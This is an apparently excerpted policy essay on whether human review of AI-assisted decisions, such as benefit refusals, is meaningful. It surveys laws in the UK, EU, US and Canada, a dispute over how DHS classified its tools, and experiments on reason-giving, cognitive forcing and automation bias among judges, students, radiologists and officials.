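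| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | No | No distinction | The person affected, on request | An overseer able to understand and override the system | Not specified for individual decisions |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 and rules | No, but notes would help to rebut the presumption | Disagreement counts as evidence of independence | The person affected, about the tool's role | Other information studied, time, authority and expertise | The organisation |
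| California, SB 947 | No, but the reviewer needs supporting information | Agreement | The worker, who learns that a human corroborated the output | Records, work product, interviews and similar material | Probably the public enforcer |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | No distinction | No individual reasons required | Trained staff and human oversight, for high-impact AI | The agency classifies its own tools |
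| Canada's Directive | The department must explain refusals at higher impact levels | Depends on the outcome, not on whether the official agreed | The person affected | A human final decision at higher impact levels | The department assesses itself |

Other laws can still require reasons. An American benefits office would have to send Mr Reed a letter discussing the evidence, regardless of what M-25-21 requires of its software.

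### The incentive to add a nominal human

In 2019 the researcher Ben Wagner coined the term "quasi-automation" for a process that is automatic except for a human who rubber-stamps the results. According to SmarterArticles, he warned that rules written for purely automated decisions would not cover it. The UK rule may give an office a reason to want such a process because, as Huq points out, the Article 22C safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even when AI materially influences them.

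An office could be strongly tempted to have staff confirm automated refusals without properly reviewing them. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims a year and could lawfully automate those decisions. If it automates them openly and 800 people ask for human intervention, at an hour per request, it needs 800 hours of staff time. If staff properly review every refusal for half an hour, it needs 5,000 hours. If they click "confirm" after forty seconds, it needs about 111 hours and can tell all 10,000 people that a human made the decision.

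The last arrangement is unlawful if the office withholds the safeguards, because forty seconds of clicking is not meaningful involvement. But it is the cheapest, and claimants can't easily tell it from the second. Claimants also do worse than they would under open automation, where 800 people would at least have received an hour of a person's attention.

There is a reasonable case for the UK's design. If Ana really decided the claim, Mr Reed has already had the human judgment that Article 22C would let him ask for. The exemption also gives offices a reason to employ real reviewers. If the safeguards applied to every AI-assisted decision, the office would have to handle the 800 requests anyway and would have less reason to spend another 5,000 hours on review. Relaxing the old law may even reduce the number of nominal reviewers, since organisations that don't use sensitive data no longer need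 one to avoid a ban.

All of this assumes that organisations classify their decisions correctly. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were likely to be making solely automated decisions. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* adds that the employers did not realise this. Some organisations may therefore have nominal reviewers because of a misunderstanding, which clearer guidance could help correct.

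Colorado's presumption makes a nominal human less useful, because a reviewer who spends forty seconds on a decision leaves no evidence to rebut it. But an organisation that proves real review escapes the disclosure and appeal duties, so it still has an incentive to fabricate the proof, which could be a page of AI-written notes on each candidate's work samples. Article 86 and the Canadian directive avoid the problem more simply, by requiring that people get an explanation whether or not a human was involved.

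### Homeland Security's classification of its tools

The American memorandum has led to an open dispute about this incentive. It defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Under the memorandum, several tools at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) were presumed to be high-impact because they could harm people's rights and safety, but the department decided that they were not, so the minimum safeguards did not apply to them. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) reports the department's explanation that staff did not fully rely on the outputs when making decisions or acting on them.

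One of them is a surveillance tower that detects people, vehicles and animals near the border and alerts agents when it has probably found a person. According to Froude, the department argues that the software only signals that something it has learned to recognise is there. On this view, the tower works like a tripwire, and what happens to the person depends on the agents who go and look.

Froude, who works for the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. Agents also cannot check what the software filtered out. More generally, she argues that people cannot unsee an AI output, and that their later actions depend on it even if they believe they are judging independently.

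Her general argument is too broad. If seeing an output always made it a principal basis for what followed, the word "principal" would add nothing. Her argument better supports a test like Colorado's, which is based on influence. But the department's reasoning doesn't fit the memorandum either. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so an agency can rely heavily on an output without relying on it fully, and the quoted definition makes no exception for outputs that a human reviews.

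The tower is a close case because an agent who drives out and finds a cow will leave. Froude's other example, an app called ELITE that immigration agents use to map possible deportation targets, looks harder to defend on the same grounds. Agents can check who lives at an address once they arrive, but by then the map has influenced which neighbourhood they visit. A duty to give reasons for each arrest would not reveal why they were in that neighbourhood.

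### The Joint Committee's finding

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered the British rules in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's finding that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee said that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

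Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act in the time available. An office can arrange those things, but it would find it much harder to show that it meets the committee's standard, because Ana may not know whether the word "refuse" shaped her view of Mr Reed's back. The surest way to meet that standard would be to have her decide before she sees the recommendation.

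The committee also wants a dedicated AI Bill. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, anyone deploying a system with significant effects on people would have to disclose it and give a "full and comprehensible explanation" of what they use it for. If that duty applied regardless of human involvement, an office could no longer use a nominal reviewer to avoid telling Mr Reed about the software. He still wouldn't learn Ana's reasons, because the office would have to explain what it uses the software for, not why it refused his claim.

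The committee said the government's approach focused on the growth AI could bring, but credited it with important steps to reduce some risks. Ministers defend the wider system of protections. In a March 2026 parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra said the UK already complied with its human rights obligations, including through the Human Rights Act. The government had two months to respond to the committee's report, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed without any commitments.

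## Experiments on writing reasons before deciding

None of the laws on human review requires reviewers to write their reasons before deciding. Researchers have tested whether the timing matters, mostly by giving judges invented cases without AI advice, which separates the effect of writing reasons from the effect of seeing a recommendation.

### The stolen bribe

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) tested 145 Chinese judges attending training courses in Hangzhou. They read about Ms Long, who was robbed by three men of a handbag containing 80,360 yuan. She chased their motorcycle in her car and knocked them down, and one died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter, and choose a sentence. Half of them also read that Ms Long was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would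 deal with the bribery, so it should not have affected the judges' decisions.

Some judges went straight to the verdict. Others first had to write down the legal and factual reasons that might support each verdict. The rest had to wait at least a minute and saw an on-screen suggestion to reread the case in the meantime.

| | Decided at once | Wrote reasons first | Waited first |
|---|---|---|---|
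| Average sentence, no bribe mentioned | 0.74 years | 0.62 years | 0.65 years |
| Average sentence, bribe mentioned | 2.04 years | 0.96 years | 0.98 years |
| Manslaughter verdicts, no bribe mentioned | 56% | 60% | 48% |
| Manslaughter verdicts, bribe mentioned | 71% | 57% | 62% |
| Time taken before deciding | 206 seconds | 322 seconds | 284 seconds |
| Confidence in the decision | 72% | 64% | 66% |

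The bribe added 1.3 years to the average sentence when judges decided immediately, but only about a third of a year when they first spent two minutes writing reasons. Each group had only 20 to 27 judges, and the difference between the two effects was only marginally significant. Liu estimates that writing reduced the bribe's effect by 0.96 years, with a standard error of 0.53, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to two years.

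Waiting reduced the effect on sentences by about as much as writing did, though that result was even less certain. If it is real, the benefit may come from thinking for longer rather than from writing reasons, and an office could get much of it by disabling the "refuse" button for a minute. Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping, expects little from waiting periods. The judges in this experiment also had good reason to use the time to think, because they had only one short case and a researcher had just asked them to consider it carefully. Ana, on her fortieth file of the day, might not spend the minute thinking about the case.

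Liu's judges also had to argue for both outcomes before choosing one, which officials rarely have to do. Psychologists call this considering the opposite. Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, report that it has reduced several biases, probably because people tend to stop looking for explanations once they have found a plausible one. Under an ordinary duty to give reasons, Ana has to defend only the outcome she chose. Liu's result is therefore better evidence for a more demanding duty than for the one in most laws.

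Writing reasons might also make judges ignore facts that should affect the sentence. To check this, Liu gave the same judges a second case, about a waiter who had not received his wages for three months and stole 23,172 yuan. Some read that he had recently been in prison for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The earlier conviction added about a year whether judges decided at once, wrote reasons or waited. Liu concludes that writing reduces the influence of irrelevant facts but not of relevant ones.

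This check is weaker than it looks because the writing task in the theft case was different. The judges wrote only about why the sentence they intended to give was appropriate. One-sided reasons may leave every influence in place, whether or not it is legitimate.

### Before the verdict or after it

Dislike of a corrupt official is a bias that nobody defends. It is less obvious what giving reasons should do when a judge faces a formal rule that produces a seemingly unfair result. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on such cases. They tested whether giving reasons makes people less inclined to depart from the rule. They also tested how bending the rule in a hard case affects the decision in the next easy one, and whether giving reasons changes that effect. This second question bears on Schauer's argument that giving reasons commits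 people in later cases.

An earlier experiment in Liu's dissertation, with a different group of judges, involved a similar conflict. A poor man riding a motorcycle hit someone while taking his wife to hospital to give birth. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the rider could easily repay. Chinese law, as Liu describes it, required the rider to pay in full. All the judges wrote reasons, some before giving their verdict and others afterwards.

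Fourteen of the 44 judges who decided first (32%) awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote first (65%). The average award was about 138,000 yuan among those who decided first and 183,000 among those who wrote first. This is stronger evidence that timing matters than the bribery experiment provided, because both groups did the same writing and the difference in verdicts would be unlikely to arise by chance.

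The judges who wrote afterwards were also more confident, at 69% against 56%. Liu suspects they had talked themselves into their verdicts. If so, Ana's habit of writing the letter ten minutes after clicking "refuse" could make her surer of a bad decision than if she had no letter to write.

Following the rule more closely isn't always an improvement, though. Someone who thinks the law should spare a man in the rider's position would say that writing reasons made the judges' decisions worse. In a benefits office, writing reasons first could make caseworkers stricter with claimants who have a sympathetic story but a weak legal case. Suppose Mr Reed had returned a form late because his back hurt too much to sit at a desk. Ana might overlook the delay if she decided quickly, but enforce the deadline if she first had to write out what the rules say.

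Two other experiments in the dissertation raise doubts about why writing works. Judges also followed the law more closely when they read arguments in more legalistic language, and when they first had to answer a difficult question about a legal definition unrelated to the case. Perhaps any reminder of legal formality makes judges more careful. If so, an office could get some of the benefit by asking Ana an unrelated legal question at the start of each day. But the definition question relies on priming, in which a brief cue is supposed to change later behaviour, and psychologists have failed to replicate many priming effects.

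### Reasons for one side

*Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?* (Chen and Libgober, 2023) tested reason-giving on many more people, but they were ordinary Americans, not judges. In the largest experiment, 4,679 Democrats and Republicans considered a highway bill randomly attributed to one party or the other. People were about 30 percentage points more likely to support the bill when it was attributed to their own party. Asking them to explain their attitude in a few sentences before choosing barely changed that gap.

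Working out the bill's costs and benefits did cut the gap, to about 19 points. It seemed to help even when people's calculations made little sense. Chen and Libgober suggest that people who only had to give reasons could fall back on a vague but plausible one, while those who did the calculation had to look at what the bill would do.

Reason-giving did somewhat better against two other biases. One was framing, in which people take more risks when they read about deaths prevented than about lives saved, although the outcomes are the same. The wording shifted choices by about 28 points, and reason-giving reduced that shift by 4 points, which could easily be chance. The other was a tendency to ignore scale. Without any procedure, people supported a crop insurance scheme about equally whether it created 500 jobs or 2,500. Giving reasons increased their response to the difference by about 10 points,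 though this result was borderline.

These findings may be compatible with Liu's, because his study used professional judges, tested a different bias and set a different task. A Republican who explains why he likes a Republican bill doesn't have to consider the case against it, whereas the Chinese judges had to write both cases. Liu cites an earlier study in which car experts valuing a vehicle were less influenced by a price they had been given if they first talked through the reasons against it.

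Wistrich and Rachlinski, a judge and a law professor who have tested many American judges, call the evidence on giving reasons "mixed". They have often studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In one case they describe, a secretary claimed compensation for mental anguish after losing her job. Administrative judges made a median award of $6,250, but the median was $50,000 among judges who had also read that she saw someone win $415,300 on a television court show. In a separate group of appeal judges, 87% thought that admitting the remark about the show would have been harmless.

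In one of their experiments, writing an explanation did not protect judges from an anchor. This makes some sense, because an explanation of why anguish deserves compensation does not show whether the right figure is $6,000 or $50,000. Ana may have the same difficulty if she sees a score before she writes. She could explain that the medical evidence is weak without noticing how much the score had influenced that judgment.

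Having to give reasons can even make some judgments worse. Wistrich and Rachlinski cite a study in which people who had to explain their preferences among strawberry jams agreed less with expert tasters than did people who chose without explaining. In another, giving reasons made people worse at predicting which advertisements others would like, but better at estimating the length of the Amazon. Wistrich and Rachlinski suspect that most of judges' work resembles the Amazon question. Most of Ana's work probably does too, although deciding whether a claimant is honest about his pain may be an exception.

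### What the reasons leave out

Reasons can also look sound while concealing what influenced the decision. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a realistic appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

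Anyone who read only those opinions would have concluded almost the opposite of what happened. The experiment was small, but *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), a later experiment with 299 judges from seven countries, also found no effect of precedent. What the judges wrote in that study differed by country.

Liu points out that the federal judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, so the writing could not change it. The study therefore doesn't show that writing first would have failed. It does show that reasons written afterward can entirely omit a strong influence, even without software to help draft them.

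In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) first confirmed that irrelevant facts influenced Chinese judges, then examined the arguments the judges gave. The judges had interpreted legal standards to suit the outcome, adjusted which laws applied, found or denied that one thing had caused another, and drawn different conclusions from the same facts. If Ana took a dislike to Mr Reed on the telephone, she could similarly argue that seven months counts as a "prolonged" gap, or that the clinic's closure wasn't the real cause. Other caseworkers make both arguments honestly, so a supervisor would have no reason to object to them.

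Liu and Li conclude that their findings cast doubt on whether reasoned elaboration guarantees transparency. The bribery experiment is compatible with this conclusion. Writing reasons first may reduce a bias, but readers of the reasons still can't see how much of it remains. Judges who knew about the bribe gave somewhat longer sentences even when they wrote their reasons first, though this difference could have been due to chance.

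### When somebody else writes

The bribery study later appeared in a journal as *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), with a different third experiment. This one tested what happens when judges delegate the writing of reasons, as many do to law clerks, and delegation reinforced the bias. It is only one experiment, but it is the closest of these studies to Ana's situation when software drafts her letters.

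One plausible explanation is that a judge who expects someone else to find the arguments has less need to check whether there are any good ones. That would apply at least as much when an AI writes the draft. A clerk told to justify a bad decision may say that they can't write a convincing opinion for it, and the judge then has to face a colleague who disagrees. An office could also set up its drafting software to raise objections. But a system built to produce refusal letters will usually produce one, and Ana can ask for another version without embarrassment.

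The comparison is imperfect in two ways. A judge usually tells a clerk which way the case should go, whereas Ana's software recommends an outcome and may draft the reasons before she has formed a view. She would then read the best case for refusal first, which is the reverse of considering the opposite. The source of the error also differs, because the Chinese judges were reacting to something they disliked about Ms Long, while software that drafts from the medical file alone would not be affected by Ana's dislike of Mr Reed. It could keep that dislike out of the letter, but this would make the letter even less useful to anyone trying to detect it.

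### Whom the reasons are for

People who must give reasons also have to answer to somebody, and the effect of this depends partly on who that is. The standard review of the research is *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. As Wistrich and Rachlinski summarise it, people are more likely to examine their own thinking if they learn before deciding that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience that has a legitimate reason to ask and whose views they don't know. Lerner and Tetlock add that it helps if the audience cares about how people decide, not just what they decide.

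These conditions explain why the timing matters. Someone who hears about the audience only after committing herself will tend to defend her decision. If she knows what the audience wants, she can save effort by providing it. Drawing on the review, Chen and Libgober also warn that extra attention doesn't reduce a bias if it doesn't bring to mind a new way of tackling the problem, and that accountability can make a bias worse when one option is easier to justify than another.

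Ana's office meets few of these conditions. She knows before she decides that a refusal will require a letter, but she also knows that Mr Reed wants the benefit. If her supervisor wants sixty letters a day and dislikes overrides, she knows his views too. Refusing is also easier to justify when the software has already drafted the reasons. Making her more accountable there might well lead to more mistaken refusals.

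An audience alone may not achieve much. In another of Liu's experiments, telling some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously made no significant difference, perhaps because nobody would know whose decisions they were. An auditor from another office who picked files at random and asked Ana how she had reached her decision would be more like the audience that Lerner and Tetlock describe. Wistrich and Rachlinski suggest a similar review for judges, in which experienced colleagues from other jurisdictions would read a few of their recent cases.

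### Who should write, and when

On this evidence, Ana should write the reasons herself, before she decides and before she reads a draft. She should also write the best case for granting the claim and the best case for refusing it. The experiments give less support to the usual arrangement, in which an official decides and then explains. They also suggest that a duty to give reasons could be worse than no duty if it lets someone else write the explanation. Wistrich and Rachlinski propose that judges who don't have time to write their reasons at least state them aloud before announcing a ruling, and Ana could do the same with a colleague.

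But supporters of the duty mainly hope that writing will send Ana back to the file. Liu's experiments could not test that, because the judges had a short case in full on the screen throughout and had to disregard an irrelevant fact. Ana has to find a fact that matters. Writing both sides might lead her to look for an innocent explanation of the seven-month gap, or she might just write two neat arguments from the software's summary.

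Some American courts issue tentative rulings, which set out the judge's provisional reasons and let the parties respond before the decision becomes final. Wistrich and Rachlinski think this practice could reduce bias, mainly because the parties can raise points the judge would not have thought of. If Ana sent Mr Reed her provisional reasons, he could tell her that his clinic had closed, even if she had never found the letter.

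## Experiments on people who decide with AI advice

Unlike Liu's judges, who had no recommendation on the screen when they wrote their reasons, Ana sees a recommendation to refuse before she opens the file. Many experiments have tested how people treat a machine's advice, but very few have made them write down why they followed it.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Experimenters show people a mixture of right and wrong advice and count two kinds of failure, accepting wrong advice (overreliance) and rejecting right advice (underreliance). If they counted only overreliance, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines the ideal as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible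 AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not an attitude, so a survey asking people whether they trust their software would not measure it.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 American crowdworkers difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. People answered alone, read advice from a language model, and answered again. The advice was right about half the time. The researchers looked only at cases where someone's first answer differed from the advice, since people who already agreed had no decision to make. Without any safeguard, people switched to the model's answer 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad.

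In Ana's office, both mistakes can hurt claimants. If having to give reasons made her suspicious of every recommendation, she might save Mr Reed's claim but then refuse a benefit to someone the software had correctly recommended.

### Early experiments on accountability

Psychologists first studied this problem with cockpit aids. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored a simulated flight. Half of them had an automated aid that announced problems and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of the problems. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students without it. These were omission errors, in which people miss something because a machine didn't report it.

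The aid also gave six recommendations that the gauges contradicted. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, but on average they followed 3.9 of the six (commission errors), and only one student followed none. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it.

Ana would make an omission error if the software's summary left out the clinic's letter and she therefore never looked for it. She would make a commission error if she found the letter but still refused the claim because the software recommended refusal.

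In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students made fewer errors of both kinds when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Holding students accountable for something narrower, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. An office that checks whether Ana has finished sixty letters is holding her accountable for something that would not make her open the file.

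Professional pilots responded differently in an earlier study by some of the same researchers. Telling them that they would have to account for their performance made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Managers would find it much harder to make caseworkers feel accountable than to tell them that they are.

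These experiments are dated because their decision aids announced events in a few words and could not write a persuasive page about a person's spinal condition. The experiments also tested accountability in general, rather than a requirement to write out reasons.

### Requiring a written reason

Almost nobody has directly tested the effect of requiring people to give reasons when they decide with AI advice. This is the central gap in the evidence, because the case for the requirement depends on the claim that writing reasons changes which recommendations a reviewer accepts. The closest test so far took place in a university classroom.

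In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked students on a data science course to draft a short research proposal. A language model then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the draft. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws: an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another 64 did the same but also had to write a brief reason for each choice.

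| | Chose only | Chose and wrote reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students accepted far fewer flawed suggestions when they wrote reasons, and this held for all four flaws. They accepted slightly more sound suggestions, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Writing reasons therefore seems to have made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more suspicious.

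A third group of students could accept every suggestion with one click, as many commercial tools allow, and 32% did. Among students who had to consider each suggestion separately but gave no reasons, 31% accepted them all. If this carries over to offices, making Ana tick eight boxes instead of one would achieve little.

The reasons were often poor. Students accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same three words, "Not really necessary". An auditor would suspect these students of rubber-stamping, although their rejections were correct. Of the students who turned down the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument. A caseworker who reasoned like those 18 would reject an invented medical finding only if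 it seemed irrelevant or contradicted the caseworker's own argument.

So the requirement improved the decisions even though the written reasons were weak evidence of thought. This is more encouraging for using the requirement to make Ana think than for using her letters to check whether she did.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending longer on the task. Their experiment had no comparison group that had to wait or write something irrelevant, whereas some of Liu's judges did have to wait. Being asked for a reason may also have hinted to students that some suggestions were bad, though a hint alone should have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too.

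The students' situation also differed from Ana's in ways that probably helped them. They had just written the proposals, so they knew the material, whereas Ana would have to read a stranger's medical file. No software offered to write their reasons. They also had to give reasons whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so the experiment gives no support to rules that require reasons only for overrides.

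Other evidence on written justification is harder to interpret. Tao and colleagues describe a Saudi programme in which students kept logs of what they asked an AI, what they accepted and why. Their writing became more fluent and they reported thinking more critically. But the logs were part of a wider course, so nobody can tell what writing down their reasons contributed.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

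Researchers have done much more work on when people see the AI's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested cognitive forcing, their term for designing software so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. The software might make them decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. In their experiment, 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations of its advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Cognitive forcing also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't.

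Later tests have had less consistent results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations when 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The methods failed particularly among people who don't enjoy hard thinking. This task is more like Ana's than choosing ingredients is, because it involves predicting something about a person from an incomplete record.

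People also abandon answers they gave before seeing the advice. Everyone in the LSAT experiment answered first, and those without a safeguard still switched to wrong advice 56% of the time. The questions were so hard that only 36% of first answers were correct, so people had good reason to doubt themselves. An experienced caseworker should have more confidence in her own view of a medical file, though she may also have learned that the software is usually right.

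What the software asks people to think about may matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing AI-generated plans and drafts. Prompts about the assumptions behind a plan seemed to help people judge whether the output contained errors, although the benefit was not uniform. In Ana's office, such a prompt might ask what would have to be true for Mr Reed's seven months without treatment to show that he had recovered. One answer is that he could have got treatment if he had needed it, which Ana could check.

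### Explanations that persuade too well

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with crowdworkers and found that when the AI was wrong, its written reasoning increased overreliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no clear effect. Tutors overrelied less than crowdworkers in most conditions, but not significantly less when written reasoning was the only explanation.

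*AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, anyone can easily check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall.

An AI-drafted refusal letter is usually a bad explanation by this test. To check a claim that the medical evidence shows improvement, Ana has to read the medical evidence, which is the work she hoped to avoid. A draft that linked each claim to a page in the file would be quicker to check. But the links would lead only to evidence the software had used, so they would help her catch a misquoted doctor but wouldn't help her notice a letter in the file that the draft never mentions.

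### Effort, rewards and warnings

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while annotating data. They made fewer corrections when a correction took extra effort. A rule that requires people to write a note only when they override the AI could discourage corrections in the same way.

Rewarding accuracy seems to help. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. They almost stopped declining once they had access to AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less, overrode it more and answered more accurately. They still declined far less often than people without AI. Ana's office has no obvious way to offer a similar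 reward, because she seldom learns whether a refusal was right.

Bo and colleagues tried three simpler remedies: a standing reminder to verify the advice, highlighting of words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and an argument for an answer without the answer itself.

| Version of the advice | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
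| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and implied answers made people reject more wrong advice, but also seemed to make them reject more right advice. Only the reminder clearly improved the balance, and it did not do so in a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every time.

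The classroom experiment looks unusually good compared with these results, because students who wrote reasons rejected more bad advice without rejecting more good advice. That makes it more important to repeat the experiment with different people and a different task.

The LSAT participants also gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they handled it correctly. Ana could therefore be most confident about some of her worst decisions and write her most confident letters about them.

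### Officials and professionals

Students and crowdworkers may be poor substitutes for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their normal work.

However, expertise does not always protect people from being misled by AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers first showed them ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most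 experienced.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found a much smaller effect. Automation bias in its purest form, where a wrong suggestion overturns a correct judgment, occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure seemed to make its effects more severe. The two studies measured different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they are too far apart for a single rate to describe how experts behave.

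Whether a mistake is too harsh or too lenient may also matter. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating if the score was labelled as an AI's than if it was labelled as a human's. A wrongful refusal is also a harsh mistake, so reviewers may be worse at correcting it when it comes from an AI, which would be bad for Mr Reed.

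Some officials follow advice selectively rather than defer to it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran a series of experiments in the Netherlands and found no general tendency to trust an algorithm more than a human expert. But in an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group. This pattern, which the researchers call selective adherence, also occurred with human advice.

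The researchers did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants. They ran the repeat shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. They suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade as people forget the scandal.

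In a follow-up, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test whether accountability weakens selective adherence. Before deciding, some participants would learn that they had to account for their decisions. The abstract describes this design but gives no result. Lerner and Tetlock's work suggests that accountability could help, provided people don't know what their audience wants to hear.

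Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, found a related pattern among Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system. Officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations did not increase their trust. So officers with good intuition can correct a bad recommendation. But if Ana already thinks that people with bad backs exaggerate, she will probably examine a recommendation to grant more closely than one to refuse.

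The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, and their oversight did not prevent the discriminatory system from discriminating. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, though the professionals' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

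Requiring written reasons might not have changed much here, since a recruiter can find a respectable reason to prefer almost any qualified candidate. The choice of software made more difference than the presence of a reviewer, which supports Green's view that agencies should have to justify their systems before using them.

### Who gets the blame

Ana may also follow the software because she fears being blamed if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would in fact blame her more. About 2,800 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions the judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation, and in others the judge had overridden its recommendation of prison.

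Following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Compared with a judge who decided alone, blame rose by about 9% of the scale when the judge agreed with the algorithm and by about 6% when the judge disagreed. These effects were small, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Advice from a probation officer had similar effects. In a second study with about 1,400 people, neither increase was significant.

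The second study suggests why following the algorithm did so little to protect the judge from blame. People who thought he should have relied more on his own judgment blamed him more for agreeing with the algorithm. When he rejected its advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed him about 33% more than people with the least.

Ozer and colleagues therefore found little support for the fear that overriding an algorithm attracts special blame. But officials act on what they expect, and Ana's supervisor may be less forgiving than the public. The scenario also involved a mistakenly lenient decision and a pedestrian's death. If Ana wrongly refuses Mr Reed, there may be no news story. If she wrongly grants a claim against the software's advice, an auditor can find her name beside the override. A written reason might then protect her by showing that she had grounds to disagree. This is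 a modest argument for requiring reasons, even if the requirement doesn't make her think harder.

### Hundreds of files

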